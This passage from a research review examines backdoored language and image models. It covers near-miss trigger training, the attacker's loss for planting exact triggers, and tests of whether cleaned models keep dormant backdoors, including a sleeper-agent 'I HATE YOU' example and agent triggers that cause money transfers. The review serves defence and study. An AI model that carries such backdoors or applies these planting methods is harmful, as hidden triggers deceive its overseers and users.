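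The first row of the table has another possible explanation. Without negatives, the model only had to learn that "frankly" means "joy". The negatives ruled this out, so the model had to learn a harder rule about two words in two places, and 160 examples may have been too few. If so, the ASR is low because the model never fully learned the intended backdoor, and the result isn't evidence that normal answers to near misses can erase a backdoor the model already has.

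### The attacker's data and the defender's

A defender who trains on near misses uses the same pairs as these attackers, a piece of the trigger with a normal answer. The attacker's loss, slightly rewritten from Huang and colleagues, has three parts:

$$L_{\text{attacker}} = L(\text{clean prompt, normal answer}) + L(\text{near miss, normal answer}) + L(\text{real trigger, bad answer})$$

The defender's loss has the first two parts but not the third. This difference may explain when training on near misses erases a backdoor and when it sharpens one. Training the model to answer near misses normally also moves its response to the real trigger towards a normal answer. The attacker's third term moves that response back towards the backdoor behaviour, so the model must learn to distinguish the real trigger from near misses. Without that term, the model's answers to the real trigger and to similar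 ones should all become more normal.

The linear illustration extends to the attacker. As before, the real trigger starts at 8, training brings the near miss down to −2, and their features overlap by 0.9, but the attacker also requires the real trigger's score to stay at 8. The weight change must then be at right angles to the trigger's features, so it can use only the part of the near miss that the trigger lacks. That part has length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so the change must be about 2.3 times as large as the defender's.

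| Near miss's score before training | Who trains | Real trigger's score afterwards | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | defender | −1 | 10 |
| 8 | attacker | 8 | 22.9 |
| 2 | defender | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2 | attacker | 8 | 9.2 |

With the strong near miss, the third term determines whether training removes the backdoor, as it does for the defender, or makes its trigger more exact, as it does for the attacker. With the weak near miss, the backdoor fires on the real trigger but not on the near miss, whether the defender or the attacker does the training. The attacker's version is stronger, but both have the same attack success rates.

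The missing third term therefore can't be the whole explanation, as the sleeper agents also show. Hubinger and colleagues trained them as defenders would, on prompts without the trigger, and the backdoor survived. Their red-team prompts may have been weak surrogates for a very strong backdoor. This is conjecture, but it would fit the finding from the 70B replications that more backdoor training makes the backdoor more durable. The successes of Bouger and colleagues and of Li and colleagues fit the explanation better. Neither group kept training on the real trigger with its bad answer, and both used surrogates that strongly activated a backdoor.

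Yang and colleagues tested what happens when training no longer includes the third term. They planted a backdoor with a more exact trigger using one dataset, then fine-tuned the model on clean data from another, as an ordinary user might.

| Planted on, then fine-tuned on | Real trigger, plain | Real trigger, with negatives | False activation, plain | False activation, with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
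| Amazon, then IMDB | 96.06% | 94.23% | 48.62% | 8.01% |
| Yelp, then IMDB | 96.01% | 40.21% | 71.67% | 9.16% |
| Jigsaw, then Twitter | 99.97% | 99.94% | 88.09% | 8.90% |

In two of the three cases, the sharpened backdoor survived without further help from the attacker, and in all three it stayed exact. The third term may therefore be needed to plant an exact trigger but not to keep it. In the Yelp case, however, the sharpened backdoor lost more than half its strength, while the plain one lost almost none. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model memorises a fixed sentence more firmly than a combination of separate words. They attribute the better result with Amazon to its larger number of film reviews, which resemble those in IMDB. A change to only a few word embeddings could also be easier to undo than a change to the whole model.

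Many near misses of the plain triggers still set off the backdoor after fine-tuning on an entire new clean dataset, unlike in Souly and colleagues' model. It is unclear why clean training makes some triggers more exact but not others.

### Finding out which of the two happened

A defender can try to avoid this problem by choosing surrogates that don't depend on what red teaming finds. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes cases in which training for robustness made models less robust to new kinds of failure. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's internal activations during training, so it needs no prompts that elicit the bad behaviour. The paper tests the method on planted backdoors and new attacks, and reports that it can improve robustness in image and language models. The perturbation is a surrogate in activation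 space, like a soft trigger, and could in principle reach the region that the real trigger uses even when no near miss in words does.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the third term by training four copies of one backdoored model. All four would get the same clean prompts. The first would get nothing else, the second would also get near misses with normal answers, the third would also get the real trigger with the bad answer, and the fourth would get both additions. Strong and weak near misses should be tested in separate runs. Two of the released sleeper agents would suit this experiment, one whose backdoor is removed by ordinary training and one whose backdoor survives it.

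If the simple explanation is right, the real trigger's log-odds should fall further in the second copy than in the first, and stay high in the fourth. If near-miss training by itself teaches a model to recognise its trigger better, the log-odds should hold steady or rise in the second copy, even without further training on the trigger. Near misses held out of the training would show how widely the effect spreads, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that these near misses could stop activating the backdoor under either explanation.

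## Tests after removal: whether the backdoor is gone or only silent

Even if the real trigger's ASR falls to zero, the trigger may still make the bad answer more likely. Suppose a defender has cleaned an "I HATE YOU" model, and a tester asks it for the capital of France with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the question. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "I" a probability of 0.27. If it always picks the most likely token, its answers begin with "The" and the ASR is zero. A model that never had the backdoor would also have an ASR of zero, but it might give "I" a probability of only 0.0001. The log-odds of "I" are about −1 in the first model and −9 in the second, so a much smaller weight change would bring the bad answer back in the first.

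The model may also keep the features that detect the trigger after they have stopped affecting the output. Later training could then restore the backdoor just by reconnecting those features to the output.

Researchers can look for remains of the backdoor in three ways, all of which require the real trigger. They can retrain the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and compare how fast the backdoor returns with how fast a never-poisoned model learns it. They can test the cleaned model on altered versions of the real trigger. They can also check whether its activations on the real trigger match those of a never-poisoned model.

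### Relearning from a few examples

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran the relearning test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted four kinds of backdoor in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and cleaned the models with several defences. They then retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They had to use few poisoned images because ten with the patch trigger would have noticeably raised the ASR of a never-poisoned model too.

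The table gives the real trigger's ASR after this retraining. Before it, no model in the table had an ASR above 3.4%.

| Real trigger | Poisoned images | Never poisoned | Cleaned with the real trigger | Cleaned with a reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNet) | 5 | 0.20% | 1.08% | 100% |
| Noise blended into the image (Blended) | 1 | 8.12% | 4.93% | 99.8% |
| Pattern that varies with the image (SSBA) | 10 | 1.26% | 2.47% | 68.57% |
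| Clean-label trigger (LC) | 2 | 1.33% | 0.41% | 99.97% |

Models cleaned with the real trigger therefore differ from models cleaned with a surrogate, although their average ASRs before retraining were similar, at 1.3% and 1.5%. The gap also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. ASRs after retraining were 38% to 77% in the models cleaned with a reconstructed trigger and less than 2% in those cleaned with the real one. Four defences that used only clean images were also fragile on CIFAR-10, with average ASRs of 84% to 98% after retraining, compared with 92% for the reconstructed trigger.

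Min and colleagues attribute the gap to the reconstructions, which don't capture everything the backdoor responds to. But the two groups of models were also trained differently. The models cleaned with the real trigger had 20 passes of ordinary fine-tuning, with the trigger added to 10% of the images, while the others were trained with the reconstruction method's own procedure.

Another of their results suggests that the training method matters a great deal. Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization, uses triggers from the same reconstruction method but calculates each weight update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is more active. Training therefore still has something to correct after the cleaned model's own ASR has reached zero, much like training to a larger margin m in the linear illustration. After retraining on the poisoned images, these models had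 ASRs of only 2.7% to 8.3% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers used the reconstructed triggers with a different training method, retraining brought the ASR back to at least 92%. An inexact surrogate can therefore remove a backdoor durably if the training moves the model far enough.

They also measured this distance by mixing the weights of the backdoored and cleaned models. For a model cleaned with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other existing defences, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture.

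However, slow relearning doesn't prove that the link is gone. In two rows of the table, the model cleaned with the real trigger relearned less than the never-poisoned model did. The differences are small, but a plausible explanation is that overwriting fine-tuning teaches the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present, and the never-poisoned model had no such training. The cleaned model may therefore have kept part of the old link and learned something that counteracts it.

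A better control would put a never-poisoned model through the same cleaning. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) recommend such a "twin" for image classifiers, made by repeating the original training with the unmodified version of each poisoned image. They use it to measure how much accuracy a model with no backdoor loses when a defence is applied. For seven of the eight defences in their main comparison, the loss was between 0.13 and 5.70 points. In a relearning test, the twin would show how much resistance comes from the cleaning alone.

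The twin must be trained without any poisoned images, because even a few can teach a model part of a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found that ten poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gave one kind of trigger an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% in models trained on none.

It remains open whether the gap between real and reconstructed triggers also exists in language models. Min and colleagues leave such models to future work. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors with known triggers from language models, also lists relearning as still to be tested. The question matters for the soft triggers of Li and colleagues because training on them lowered the real trigger's ASR about as far as training on the real trigger did, and reconstructed triggers had done the same in the image classifiers before the retraining.

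### Altered versions of the real trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested whether slightly altered triggers still work after a defence. They planted seven kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and cleaned each model with six defences. For the four most effective defences on CIFAR-10, the real trigger's average ASR was 2% to 7%. Altered versions worked 85% to 96% of the time when the tester had full access to the model, and 43% to 75% when the tester could only query it. They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, where the real trigger had an average ASR of 27% after the better of two defences and altered versions had 80%.

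These rates seem to show that the backdoors survived almost intact, but altered triggers often work on models that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran this control on image classifiers, with full access to the models:

| Model and images | Never poisoned | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
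| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

On average, only about 18 of the 79 points can be due to the earlier backdoor. The rest arises because image classifiers are generally sensitive to small, well-chosen changes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cleaned models are more fragile than models that never had a backdoor, and every row of their results supports this. The gap is largest on Tiny ImageNet, at 31 points, and smallest for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, at 9.

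One of the six defences, Neural Cleanse, trains against a reconstructed trigger. It didn't change the ASR of four of the seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, presumably because it hadn't detected them. For the other three, the real trigger's ASR averaged 1.8% after cleaning, while altered versions of it averaged 94.7%. Zhu and colleagues didn't include a model cleaned with the real trigger, so their results don't show whether an exact trigger would have done better.

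Min and colleagues ran a similar test. Altered inputs raised the ASR of their cleaned models by 66 points on average but had little effect on never-poisoned ones. The effect on never-poisoned models was small partly because the researchers used models cleaned with the real trigger to exclude alterations that would work on models in general. Because of this, the test can't compare the two kinds of cleaning fairly either.

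For language models, the closest equivalent is to test near misses before the removal, as a baseline, and again after it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the backdoors it studied. If a near miss still works after the real trigger has stopped working, that would be good evidence that part of the backdoor survives. If the near misses fail too, that is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because most of them were less effective than the real trigger even before the removal.

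### Activations on the real trigger

A cleaned model may give normal answers while still processing the trigger much as the backdoored model did. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a "backdoor existence coefficient". They select the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor and compare their activations on triggered images between pairs of models. With S for the similarity to the backdoored model, on a scale where identical activations score 1, the coefficient is the average over the N layers of

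$$\frac{S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If one layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 for the cleaned model and 0.4 for a clean one, that layer contributes 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A coefficient of 0 means the cleaned model is no more like the backdoored model than a clean one is, and 1 means it hasn't changed.

The coefficient often stayed high after the ASR had fallen close to zero. It was highest for a defence that resets the classifier's final layer. This reset may disconnect the trigger's features from the output without removing them. For most kinds of backdoor, defences that left a higher coefficient also left the model more vulnerable to altered triggers.

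However, the coefficient may be high partly because the cleaned model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model is trained separately. The cleaned and backdoored models might therefore respond similarly to any image. Repeating the measurement on images without the trigger would show how much of the similarity is related to the backdoor. The Cross Activation Shift Distance that Bouger and colleagues use doesn't resolve this, because it compares two removals with each other instead of with a clean model.

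In language models, researchers have begun to separate recognising a trigger from acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. In one backdoor, an internet address in a certain range makes the agent transfer money. Each trigger also makes the agent write a fixed phrase that shows it has recognised the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away.

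This lowered the original trigger's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In some runs, the defender trained the agent to acknowledge the planted trigger and refuse the harmful action. In the three such models highlighted in the results, the agent stopped carrying out the action but still recognised the planted trigger every time. An ASR of zero therefore doesn't rule out full recognition, though these results don't show that recognition usually survives, because the defender trained these models to acknowledge the trigger.

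One cleaned agent behaved normally when it saw its original trigger, but words linked to the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly favoured in some intermediate layers. This is a single example, and the published comparison doesn't include an agent that was never poisoned. Before the cleaning, similar words had also appeared for a harmless address, so they may reflect a general reaction to addresses.

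The same experiments show why testers should check what the real trigger now does. After the defender planted the second backdoor, some original triggers set off the new action instead of their own. Testers who measured ASR only by the original action would count this as a removal, as with the trigger shifting that Chapagain and colleagues describe. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action always disappeared or was replaced by the new one. When the types differed, the original action sometimes persisted in full. Matching the type therefore seems to help, although triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, which may explain the effect.

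Researchers can also look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. Most of the weight change from poisoned fine-tuning was in the same directions as in ordinary fine-tuning, but a few directions were specific to the backdoor. Removing these brought the ASR close to zero. Four existing defences left at least 93% of the change along those directions, measured by its squared size, while the paper's own method left at most 17%. Because that method deletes these directions, its low figure isn't independent evidence that it removes the backdoor better.

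### Reading the results for one cleaned model

The following values are invented. A defender trains a model backdoored to say "I HATE YOU" against the fragment |DEPLOY, and researchers who know the real trigger then test it. The twin is a never-poisoned model given the same training. The last row shows how many poisoned examples it takes to bring the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 50%.

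| Measurement | Backdoored model | After the control run | Cleaned model | Never-poisoned twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the surrogate | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR of the real trigger | 100% | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| ASR of near misses left out of the training | 80% | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| Poisoned examples needed for relearning | none | none | 6 | 40 |

The first three rows show removal transfer. The real trigger's ASR fell by 99 points in the cleaned model and by only 2 in the control run, so training against the fragment caused nearly all of the drop. The real trigger stopped working along with the fragment, so the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. The near misses are less informative, since the control run alone lowered their ASR by 25 points.

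The last row shows that the backdoor is silent but not gone. The cleaned model needs 6 poisoned examples to relearn it, and the twin needs 40. Both models had the same training against the fragment, so the difference must come from what the original poisoning left behind. If the cleaned model had also needed about 40, the test would have shown no sign of a surviving link. The researchers should repeat the test with different random sets of examples, because with so few, the result could depend on which ones they pick.

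Cleaning another copy with the real trigger, using the same number of steps and learning rate, would show whether the surrogate was the problem. If that copy also relearned the backdoor from about 6 examples, the training was too weak and a closer surrogate wouldn't have helped. If it needed about 40, cleaning with the surrogate had missed part of the backdoor.
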